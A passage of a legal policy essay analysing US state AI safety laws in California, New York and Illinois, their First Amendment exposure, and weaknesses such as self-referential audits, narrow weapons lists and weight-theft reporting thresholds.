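The objection is stronger when a law grants open-ended powers. New York's office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it thinks they will promote safety and transparency. A hostile official could use that power to demand explanations of a chatbot's political answers, though a court might well block the demand.

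Duty 3(b) restricts information because of what people can learn from it. The legislature should admit this and defend the restriction with evidence. The short list of weapons is the main protection against abuse, because officials can't extend the restriction to opinions unless the legislature changes the law.

### Whether the revised law still protects anyone

Salib argues that a law narrowed aggressively to pass strict constitutional tests will provide far less safety than one drafted mainly to be effective. Illinois's SB 315 seems to support his argument. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. But *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own published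 framework. The auditor does not measure what the model can do or decide whether its safeguards are adequate, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year.

Some weaknesses in these laws are unrelated to speech doctrine, though. Under SB 53, developers must report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The First Amendment did not require that change, since a report that weights were stolen is purely factual. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they secure their weights but sets no minimum security standard, although a court would probably review such a standard under the most lenient test.

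AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a policy reason, and a legislature that disagreed could add strong rules on security, testing and AI agents without much constitutional risk.

Safety and survival in court conflict most in duty 3(b), the rule on written answers about weapons. A short list of weapons makes the rule easier to defend, but Salib notes that AI systems can already invent chemical weapons deadlier than VX, and no list would include a newly invented weapon. The legislature could instead cover "any substance capable of killing thousands of people", but developers would then have to guess which unfamiliar chemicals qualified, and might block many answers about ordinary chemistry.

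The short list also gives developers less reason to improve their models. Salib compares broad output rules to vehicle-emissions standards, which push manufacturers to find their own technical solutions. But a developer could satisfy duty 3(b) by adding a filter for a dozen named agents, without making the model itself harder to misuse.

Requiring more testing when a model answers questions about tear gas would restore some of this lost protection. But if those tests found nothing on the list, the developer could release the model, even if examiners suspected that a determined user could get something worse from it.
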